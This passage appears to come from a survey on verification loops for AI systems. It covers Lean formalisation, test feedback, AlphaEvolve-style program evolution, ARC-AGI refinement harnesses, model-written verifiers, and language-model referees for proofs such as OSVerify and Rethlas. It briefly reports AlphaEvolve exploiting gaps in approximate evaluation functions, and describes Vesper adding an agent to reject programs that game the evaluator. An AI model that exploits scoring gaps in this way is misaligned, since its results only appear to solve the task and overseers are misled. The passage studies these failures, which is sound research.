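A much larger formalisation effort accompanied the 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 99 already had complete Lean proofs. The Turing Agent team worked on some of the other 22 and reports completing three. The 3-SAT theorem required 108 auxiliary results, and a theorem about random hypergraphs required 27.

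The third success is narrower than its title suggests. The manuscript's main result concerns number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0, as on a clock face. Turing Agent proved the corresponding theorem for characteristic zero, which includes the ordinary rational and real numbers. Its proof also relied on a theorem in OpenAI's existing Lean code that contained the main argument. The paper explains this, but it would not be clear from a list of verified problems alone.

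### Compilers and tests

A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language, and tests run the code that compiles on chosen inputs. Both usually give details beyond pass or fail, and these details help a model repair its code. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for optimisation contests. When a program failed some of the public cases, the model fully repaired it on the next attempt 52% of the time. Without the error messages and the result for each case, the rate fell to 36%. Final scores did not differ reliably with and without these details, perhaps because the model had many more attempts in which to catch up.

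Passing the tests shows only that a program behaves as expected on those inputs, and the tests themselves may be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid solution. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, and a cleaned-up set of 500 came from the remainder. A year later, researchers found that the tests for 26 of those 500 tasks let incorrect repairs pass. A model that revises its code until the tests pass will change correct code if a test wrongly rejects it, and will stop too soon if the tests miss an error.

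### How AlphaEvolve breeds programs

Many problems have no pass mark. A delivery route can nearly always be a little shorter, so the useful feedback is a score. The best-known loop of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot change. The system then repeats five steps:

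1. It draws a parent program from its database, favouring high scores, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs, their results and the user's advice into a prompt.
3. A language model writes changes to the parent, as blocks of lines to find and lines to put in their place.
4. The evaluation function runs the new program for a fixed time and returns its score.
5. The new program joins the database. When the database is full, the system removes programs that rank poorly on measures such as score and diversity.

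*ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the editing and database steps in detail. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains that the original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to find better ones.

The database keeps weaker programs because a search that builds only on the best one soon produces small variations on one idea. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve runs several separate populations, called islands, and sometimes copies a good program from one to another. DeepEvolve, an extension described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), keeps up to 25 programs on five islands and copies the best ones to neighbouring islands every 25 rounds. A separate archive holds ten more, chosen for variety as well as performance, and each prompt includes five of them.

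Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. A typical task is to find the network of 50 points that has the most links without containing a triangle or a loop of four. Conventional software changes one link at a time and can test millions of networks with the computation needed for a few calls to a language model. The researchers therefore usually had AlphaEvolve write search programs instead of networks, so that one call to the model could start a very large search. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds.

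The form of the score also matters. In one problem, the researchers wanted an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. A score that counts the touching cylinders gives no credit for a near miss, but one based on the distances between cylinders shows whether each change brought them closer. The search was faster and more successful with the distance score. AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled on problems that had no smooth score of this kind.

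According to Google DeepMind's announcement, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 open problems and beat it on 20%. In the 67-problem study, it matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several. These problems suit the method because anyone can measure a proposed construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

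Google has put some of the resulting programs into use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that one change to the Spanner database cut a measure of excess writing to storage by 20%. In another project, a neural network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid went from finding a workable plan in 14% of cases to finding one in over 88%. The company chose to publish these successes, and the announcement gives no count of failures. According to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026.

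An answer can score highly on tests without being correct in every case. In a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for every prime number the evaluation function tried. To show that it always works, the researchers gave it to Deep Think, a reasoning system that wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof then translated the proof for three dimensions into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

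Scores can also be approximate. A function that must be positive everywhere may pass a test that evaluates it only at selected points, and Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such gaps.

### Successors, and the price of a population

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but several groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. In AlphaEvolve, fixed rules choose the parent program and the model only proposes changes to it. Successors from 2026 give the model more to do. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, in which a coding agent can consult the whole database while it edits, and another agent rejects programs that exploit the evaluation function. *AgentDiscover* (2026) places Vesper among systems that still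 use a fixed rule to choose the parent, and argues for a much simpler system. The agents in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) persist throughout the search and design their own experiments.

Keeping a population may not be worth the cost. Xu and colleagues tested several methods on 40 programming contest problems, giving each method 600,000 tokens per problem, or about four dollars' worth. They counted every token, including those in the old programs that a population method copies into each prompt.

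| Method | Programs tested per problem | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs, no revision | 96 | 1426 |
| Population of programs (a version of ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1458 |
| Short chains that build on the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |
| Short chains that each start from nothing | 54 | 1560 |

Old programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which left fewer tokens for new programs. Sampling without revision tested the most programs but never used the feedback. Short chains of revision did better than both ShinkaEvolve and sampling without revision. The small difference between the two kinds of short chain is not statistically reliable.

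The result comes mainly from one model and from the researchers' own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve. The budget of 27 programs is also small and gives a population little time to develop, whereas a typical AlphaEvolve run uses thousands of model calls. But even with double the budget, ShinkaEvolve finished 108 points behind the chains that build on the best program.

Budgets can change which method wins. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each, with 200 rounds per run. On a task about sending data between cloud computing sites, a method called EvoX had the worst expected score of the three after a single run, but it came first when the researchers kept the best of 40 runs. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while another method, OpenEvolve, did best with 36 runs of 22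 rounds. Most papers in the field report one to three runs at a single length, so their rankings may not hold at other budgets.

### Puzzles that contain their own tests

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The example pairs also serve as tests. A refinement loop can write a program for the suspected rule, run it on the example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs, cell by cell. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of refinement the defining theme of the 2025 contest.

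A program can pass every example and still follow the wrong rule. If each example contains one red shape that is also the smallest, a program that moves the red shape and a program that moves the smallest shape will both pass. They may produce different outputs on the new grid, where the loop has no feedback.

The best-known system is Poetiq's refinement harness for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the contest, verified that the harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31, which works out to roughly $130 for each additional puzzle solved. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost.

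Those figures are now far out of date. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task, less than half the cost of Poetiq's system, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). This fits ARC Prize's expectation that model developers would build such refinement into their own products. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November.

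The contest itself allows only limited hardware and no internet access, and its winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams exceeded 85% on the private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entrant's system, in which separate agents write and test programs, and a refiner inspects their work and revises the answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and a twelve-hour limit. Frieder credits many choices in design and training, so the score does not show how much the refiner contributed.

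The newer ARC-AGI-3 replaces still grids with small games whose rules the player must discover, so feedback comes from the game's response to each move. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard harness.

### Retrieved documents

A search provides information but doesn't evaluate an answer. DeepEvolve adds search to the evolutionary loop. One model plans questions, another searches for answers, and a third turns the findings into a proposal that a coding agent implements. DeepEvolve still uses the evaluation function to judge the resulting program.

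A single fact can redirect a search. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points on a finite grid with q points on each side. With no hint, it found sets smaller than the full grid of q² points by an amount that grows like q log q. The researchers then told it that a reduction of about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets with a reduction of that order and eventually matched the known result. When q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

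The hint was true, and the evaluation function could confirm each construction. Questions of history or medicine may have no such function. The model must judge whether the passage is reliable and whether it supports the answer, which brings back many of the problems of self-critique.

### Physical experiments

In a laboratory loop, the model proposes recipes, people or robots carry them out, an instrument measures the results, and the model uses those results to choose the next recipes. A round may take days, so it makes sense to test many recipes at once, often on a plastic plate with 96 small wells. People normally still choose the goal, decide which materials are safe and available, and keep the equipment running.

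Measurement noise makes it risky to build on the best result. Suppose 96 recipes all have a true yield of 100 milligrams, and measurements are typically off by about 10 milligrams in either direction. The highest reading will be around 125 on average. A model that treats this reading as accurate will generate explanations for a 25% improvement that never happened, and its next round will start from a recipe no better than the rest. Testing the apparent winner again takes one more well and usually exposes the error. Oved and colleagues took the same precaution in software. One of their tasks used random workloads, so they ran each winning program again before recording its score.

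Testing candidates in simulation first can save laboratory time by removing weak ones, but a simulator is only as accurate as its model of the real system. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve designed circuits for its Willow quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier designs, which made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on the device. Running a circuit on the processor tests it against faults that a simplified simulation might leave out.

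### When models write the checks

Most tasks in ordinary work come without tests. Writing tests by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to ask models to do it. Veritas, a harness for this purpose, gives a coding agent the task and its starting files. The agent must write a verifier before anyone has attempted the task, so it cannot try the verifier on real attempts.

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. A header lists exactly what evidence the verifier will receive. A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline service supplies requirements that a task may not mention, such as asking a customer to confirm before issuing a refund. Nine principles guide how the agent writes the verifier. One is that a correct solution must pass even if it looks different from the expected one.

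An agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking, but the database shows whether it did. In one customer-service task, a verifier from a plain coding agent accepted a conversation because it contained a date of birth, even though the database showed that no identity check had taken place. The Veritas version checked the database and rejected the attempt.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well these verifiers agreed with the official ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half of all attempts are correct and a verifier passes half of them, chance alone gives 50% agreement, so a verifier that agrees 90% of the time has a kappa of (0.9 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.8. A missing verdict counts as a mistake. With the same model throughout, Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven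 ordinary harnesses and 0.16 for the worst. It also led on three other benchmarks, but scored only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

The mistakes were mostly false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by construction. A loop with such a verifier would often discard a correct answer and keep revising, as happened when GPT-4 judged its own graph colourings. More information can make this worse. Without the nine principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and its kappa on customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

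The advantage also disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's coding agent wrote better verifiers on all three benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether better agreement leads to better revisions inside a loop.

Actual attempts at a task can help improve its checker. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents write checkers for 33 desktop applications, then ran about 15 practice tasks on each. A language model judged every run separately. When the model and the checker disagreed, the system looked for the cause and repaired the checker if it was at fault. The finished checkers agreed with human judges more closely than a language model did, especially when success depended on details that a screenshot does not show. The repairs depended on the model's judgement, so a fault in a checker would have survived if the model made the same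 mistake.

### The same system with and without tests

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a system that improves other software cannot try out its own changes. An executor model repairs faults in code. An optimiser model reads records of the executor's failures and edits the executor's harness, meaning its instructions, tools and workflow. In some versions the optimiser may also rewrite its own harness, which the researchers call self-evolution. Verification here means that the optimiser can run an edited harness on a training task before submitting it.

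Each version had six rounds of editing. The researchers then used 50 validation tasks to choose a harness and 108 new tasks to test it.

| Optimiser | Can rewrite its own harness | Can test edits first | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | | | 34.0% |
| Basic | No | No | 39.2% |
| Self-evolving | Yes | No | 31.8% |
| With tests | No | Yes | 39.8% |
| Self-evolving, with tests | Yes | Yes | 41.1% |

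Without tests, the self-evolving optimiser never produced a harness that beat the starting one on the validation tasks. Wang and colleagues think it wrote mistaken lessons into its own instructions, then relied on them in later rounds. Because no new harness did better, the optimiser's 31.8% is a second measurement of the starting harness, which first scored 34.0%. This two-point difference is noise, and it is larger than the gap between the last two rows. Each row also comes from a single run of the optimiser. The nine-point difference between the self-evolving versions is harder to attribute to noise, but the experiment needs repeating.

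The paper also proves a limit on what rereading can achieve. Suppose a tool call failed either because it ran out of time or because it had the wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the probability of the first cause before looking at the evidence, and let β measure how similar the existing evidence would look under the two causes, from 0 (the evidence reveals the cause) to 1 (it is no help at all). Then

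```
chance of a wrong repair, rereading only     ≥ λ × (1 - λ) × β²
chance of a wrong repair, after n new checks ≤ 1/2 × β × ρ[1] × ... × ρ[n]
```

where each ρ measures in the same way how little a new check distinguishes the causes. Both lines assume that the optimiser makes the best possible use of its evidence. With equally likely causes and β = 0.8, rereading leaves at least a 16% chance of choosing the wrong repair, however long the model thinks. Three new checks with ρ = 0.5 bring the chance down to 5% or less. The formula assumes that the checks are informative, and a test that gives the same result under both causes has ρ = 1 and achieves nothing.

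VERSE adds more elaborate testing tools to four existing optimisers. With self-evolution, it outscored the original optimiser in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. Without self-evolution, it scored lower than the original in eight of the 16. For one optimiser, removing the testing tools barely changed the score, because it had stopped using them after its first nine tests all showed that its edits didn't work.

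In records from 18 runs, only 17 of 170 tests showed an edit fixing a failing task it was meant to fix. The edits that the optimisers submitted repaired 148 validation tasks and broke 134 others, counting only changes that appeared again on a rerun. Half of all the apparent changes did not reappear. An optimiser that tests its edits only on failing tasks cannot notice when they break working ones. The self-evolving versions learned to include working tasks and did so in 34 of their 81 tests, compared with 2 of 89 for the other versions.

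## Language models as verifiers

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. Translating them into Lean allows a decisive check, but it takes time and can change a theorem's meaning. Many loops for research mathematics therefore leave the proof in English and use a language model as the referee.

Using a language model as a verifier resembles self-critique, which often made answers worse in the experiments of 2023 and 2024. But a written proof gives the verifier more to check than a bare answer does. Each step should follow from earlier ones, so the verifier can test it without having had the idea behind it. However, one wrong step can invalidate a twenty-page proof, and the verifier has to find it.

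### A pipeline for Olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets high-school students six problems over two days and requires full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop that works with any strong general model. They ran it on the 2025 problems without web search or other tools. It has six steps:

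1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions demand rigour and tell it to offer a partial result rather than guess.
2. The model reviews its work and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the model acts as a verifier, going through the solution step by step and writing a bug report.
4. As an option, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that it finds mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution, and the loop returns to step 3.
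6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens to think about one request, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 makes a second request so that the model has another 32,768 tokens for thinking.

The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument. For example, a proof might conclude from A > B and C > D that A - C > B - D, which is false when A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0, because 2 is not greater than 4. The verifier then skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier assumes the step is true and carries on, so it can still find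 problems later in the proof.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models. When the evaluation project MathArena had the same models write 32 solutions per problem and submit the one they thought best, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. This comparison does not show how much the verifier contributed, because the two methods differed in several ways, including the prompts and the amount of thinking, and Huang and Yang could run their whole procedure several times per problem. MathArena later tested the pipeline on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code became public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it, though the pipeline again used more computation.

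Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's accuracy, but their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error and that running it again usually catches one it has missed. More often, it flags gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial. These false alarms do less harm than those in Stechly's graph-colouring experiments, where GPT-4 could respond only by changing a correct colouring. A model that has written a correct proof can respond by explaining the step in more detail.

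### Aletheia and research problems

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which use ordinary language. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it runs on Gemini Deep Think and can search the web to check theorems and citations. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that Aletheia produced a paper on constants in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. They also tried it on 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and it answered four on its own.

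When successes are that rare, even a verifier with a low error rate can pass more wrong proofs than right ones. If a system offered proofs for all 700 problems and four were right, a verifier that wrongly passed 5% of the others would leave mathematicians with about 35 wrong proofs to read alongside the four right ones.

A smaller test, FirstProof, gives a clearer picture of Aletheia's verifier. It consists of ten questions from mathematicians' own research, whose answers were unpublished until February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent, built on different Gemini models. Both versions submitted proofs for the same six problems, and for the other four they either reported finding no solution or ran out of time. The developers had designed Aletheia to hold back doubtful answers because they believe many mathematicians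 would trade some problem-solving power for greater reliability.

Most of the experts consulted accepted at least one of the two proofs for each of the six problems, though on one problem the vote was only five to two. Feng's team chose which proof to put forward, partly using its own expertise. Nine of the twelve proofs that Aletheia submitted as finished were right. Of the other three, one used an outdated meaning of a term in the question, experts judged another inadequate, and the third contained a serious error.

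The serious error was in a proof about symmetries of geometric spaces. The proof assumed that a number called the Euler characteristic must be even whenever a symmetry of the space pairs up all its points. This step is valid only if the space satisfies a finiteness condition, which the proof did not establish. After Aletheia's verifier passed the proof, Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed it line by line under a separate prompt. It rated the proof fixable and revised it, but the error remained.

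### A fresh referee for every draft

People who have spent days on an argument tend to read what they meant to write rather than what they wrote. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rethlas, an open-source system that tries to avoid the equivalent problem in a language model. Its generation agent keeps its context from round to round, along with notes on examples, counterexamples and failed approaches. The agent searches a database of theorems and writes a "blueprint", a series of lemmas with proofs that ends in the theorem to be proved.

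Each blueprint goes to a verification agent that starts with an empty context. The agent sees the blueprint and its references, but not how the author arrived at them. It returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair. The loop accepts a blueprint only when both lists are empty.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this design, which Liu helped to develop. A language model's output depends on everything in its context. If that context contains an hour of reasoning in favour of a false lemma, the lemma will probably look well supported. A fresh referee has only the written proof, so it cannot fill a gap with reasoning that the author left out. The author needs its memory to avoid retrying approaches that have already failed.

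In one case, Lean later confirmed the referee's verdict. The mathematician D. D. Anderson had asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is also quasi-complete, which is a stronger property. Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes, using a theorem from a neighbouring field that was not obviously relevant. A second system, Archon, then turned the proof into about 19,000 lines of Lean over roughly 80 hours, and Lean accepted it. Archon had to fill some gaps that the referee had allowed. One was a missing proof that a map between two structures never merges two elements, which was needed to show that the structures match exactly. Ju and colleagues consider these details small enough for a human mathematician to pass over too.

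Liu also compares Rethlas with similar models working alone through their web interfaces:

| Problem | Model alone | Rethlas |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy in algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: right apart from one citation, in 44 minutes |
| Roots of polynomials from matroids | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in about five hours |
| Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of expert guidance | GPT-6 Astra with a stricter referee: right proof without guidance |
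| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | No draft passed the referee in three runs |

Rethlas's developers ran the tests themselves, on only four problems. Rethlas also had its own search tools, notes and working methods, any of which might explain the difference. No reported comparison keeps the author the same and changes only whether the referee starts afresh. The results therefore support Rethlas as a whole more than they support separating the author from the referee, which remains plausible but has not been tested directly.

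The failure in the last row is mildly encouraging because the referee was probably right to reject all three drafts. Rethlas appears from the logs to have confused closely related concepts. Danus, a larger system in which many agents share results that have passed a referee, later solved the problem.

The citation in the first row shows a weakness in the referee, which accepted it even though its instructions include checking that a cited result exists and applies. Rethlas must quote every outside theorem in full, but it could not obtain the copyrighted book containing the theorem it needed, so it cited a survey instead. The proof in the survey refers to the right theorem in the book, but the survey's statement leaves out the part that Rethlas needed.

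### Searching for errors, then confirming them

A referee has to search the whole proof for errors and also decide whether anything it finds is serious. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give these jobs to separate agents in a system called OSVerify. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is too simple to divide. Together with the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
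2. An error proposer examines each piece, with the problem and the full proof still in view. It lists suspected errors and explains how each would invalidate the proof.
3. A validator takes one suspected error at a time and labels it not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times, and the error's score is the number of votes for "substantial".
4. The highest-scoring error sets the score for the whole proof, since one fatal error is enough. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

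Suppose the proposer flags three possible errors, which receive 1, 4 and 15 votes. With a threshold of 15, OSVerify rejects the proof. If the highest count had been 9, the proof would have gone on to a human expert. The proposer can flag many possible errors because the validator can dismiss the unfounded ones.

The method assumes that confirming a particular error is easier than finding it. For example, one solution in Hard2Verify, a benchmark of competition solutions, discusses a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and claims that every cut must run all the way across. Expert annotators had marked the whole solution as correct. Once someone questions the claim, though, a quick drawing is enough to refute it. If one wide rectangle sits above two narrow ones, the cut between the narrow ones stops at the wide one. Nie and colleagues found the mistake when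 they re-examined the benchmark, and changed the label on this solution and four others.

OSVerify is designed to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones, because a correct proof of a hard problem is rare and rejecting it could mean losing a discovery. Nie and colleagues tested it with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that they chose because it was too weak to solve hard problems reliably. The table gives the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected within the 5% limit. Putnam100 contains problems from an undergraduate competition, and FirstProof-Eval uses research problems from FirstProof.

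| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote of 16 judges | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A single judge outputs only pass or reject, so there is no threshold to adjust. On two of the benchmarks, it rejected more than the allowed 5% of correct proofs. The only rule within that limit was to pass every proof, which scores 0 regardless of how many wrong proofs the judge caught.

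The benefit to a human reader depends on how rare right proofs are. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, R the share of wrong proofs that the verifier rejects, and F the share of right proofs that it rejects. Then

```
proofs to read per right proof = 1 + (1 - p) × (1 - R) / (p × (1 - F))
```

If 2% of candidate proofs are correct, an expert with no verifier must read an average of 50 proofs to find a correct one. With F at 5% and the rejection rates from Putnam100, a vote reduces that number to about 33, OSVerify to about 16, and OSVerify with the trained validator to about 6.

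More voting does not close the gap. On Putnam100, raising the number of judges from 16 to 64 changed the rejection rate from 41.4% to 39.7% in one set of recorded votes. Extra votes give a more accurate estimate of the judge's usual verdict, but they don't make that verdict better. OSVerify also did better than voting with the same number of tokens. The validator also helps other error-finding methods. On Hard2Verify, it raised the rejection rate of a multi-agent debate from 78.8% to 84.6%, still within the 5% limit.

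The table somewhat overstates performance, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they measured performance. For a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 correct proofs of other Putnam problems. With a 5% limit on rejecting correct proofs, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 incorrect proofs in Putnam100 (77.6%) and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting had no usable threshold at that limit and rejected nothing. At a 10% limit, voting rejected 29.3% of the incorrect proofs and OSVerify rejected 81.0%. OSVerify has a real advantage on this benchmark, but a 5% limit allows only two mistakes on 50 correct proofs, so a single proof can change the result substantially.

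The trained validator's success on Putnam100 needs more caution, because Nie and colleagues trained it partly on other Putnam problems. The correct proofs in Putnam100 are also official solutions, while the wrong ones come from language models, so a verifier could score better by learning to recognise the style of each. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the correct and the wrong solutions, training brought no improvement. Nie and colleagues suggest another reason for this, that the validator was already confirming nearly every real error the proposer found. On the research problems, which were not used in training, the gain was about four points, and the best version still accepted more than a third of the wrong proofs.

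OSVerify can also serve as the referee in Rethlas. Together, the two systems proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several areas of number theory and geometry. They used no formal proof checker, and human experts confirmed the results.

### Errors that survived review

According to Liu, about half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. These corrections give only a minimum for the number of faulty papers, because specialists could not have read hundreds of research papers in a few days.

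Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra to review eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found at least one substantive mistake in every paper. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision. Nie and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the reviews produced, so it is unclear how much expert time OSVerify saves on papers of this kind.

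In another case, the errors invalidated the proof. Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two constructions in representation theory give the same result, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times and raised no objections, but OSVerify found another error that broke the argument. Liu, who reports the case, helped develop OSVerify, and a developer's account is more likely to include successes than failures. Still, the case shows that several ordinary reviews can miss a serious error.

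### Shared blind spots

Repeated checking works well only if the checks fail independently. Suppose a verifier misses 20% of serious errors on average. If every error has a 20% chance of escaping each check, the chance that it escapes five checks is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000. But if the verifier always misses the same 20% of errors and catches the rest, that 20% still escapes after five checks. A loop can make matters worse, because the author keeps revising until the verifier finds no more errors, which leaves only the errors it cannot detect.

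*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports errors of this kind. In a test on 21 research proofs, a model that judged each proof as a whole rejected eight of the ten wrong ones. The two it missed relied on false mathematical claims, presented in a rigorous-looking form, about subjects the model did not know well. A generator with the same gaps in its knowledge could produce such a proof by mistake, and a fresh context would not help the referee because it would still lack the knowledge needed to find the error.

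To address this, Sun has the verifier expand every step of the proof and record which statements come from the proof, which come from outside sources and which are routine. An outside statement needs either its own proof or a precise citation. A step that the verifier cannot justify stays open, and the verifier accepts the proof only when no open steps remain. If it finds an apparent error, it must check again before rejecting the proof.

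This method rejected all ten wrong proofs but also failed to verify three of the eleven correct ones. One of the three relied on a convention that specialists leave unstated, that the groups under discussion can be written as groups of matrices. The verifier was right that the general definition does not guarantee this. Under Sun's rule, an unexplained step is enough to withhold acceptance, whereas OSVerify rejects a proof only after confirming an error. The stricter rule suits a loop in which the author can supply more detail on request. It is less suitable as a final filter, because it would have discarded 27% of the correct proofs in this small sample.

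Using another company's model as the referee might also help, since models with different training should have somewhat different gaps. Many loops don't do this. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), the agents are all instances of GPT-5 with different prompts. The referee that accepted Rethlas's faulty citation was GPT-5.4, checking the work of GPT-5.5. Even closely related models can fail in different places. The two Gemini-based versions of Aletheia each failed on a problem that the other solved, one by misreading the problem and the other by making the Euler characteristic error. But Feng and colleagues did not report whether either version would have caught the other's mistake.

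The most relevant case is a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra reviewed the draft in twelve separate rounds and found no error, and neither did human reviewers. OSVerify then found a mistake using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. A different way of searching had found a mistake that reviews by two model families missed, but one proof can't show how often that happens. A proper test would have models from several families judge the same set of wrong proofs, with the same instructions and budget, and count how many errors they all miss.

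## Turning feedback into a better answer

Once a verifier has found an error, the model still has to fix it. This step can fail because the feedback is wrong or vague, which a better verifier would solve. It can also fail because the model writes a bad draft despite good feedback, and in that case improving the verifier doesn't help.

Improving the feedback while keeping the same model helps show whether repairs fail because of the feedback or because of how the model uses it. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues asked programmers to explain the faults in programs that GPT-4 had written, then gave GPT-4 those explanations in place of its own. The share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could evidently fix many faults that it could not diagnose. Almost half the repairs still failed, and the experiment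 does not show whether the human explanations or GPT-4's use of them was at fault, because that would require feedback known to be correct.

### Nineteen models with exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, chose writing tasks that a program can check completely. They fall into three families:

- **Exact length:** the text must have a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and include certain words or phrases.
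- **Lexical:** given words must appear in the text, sometimes at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
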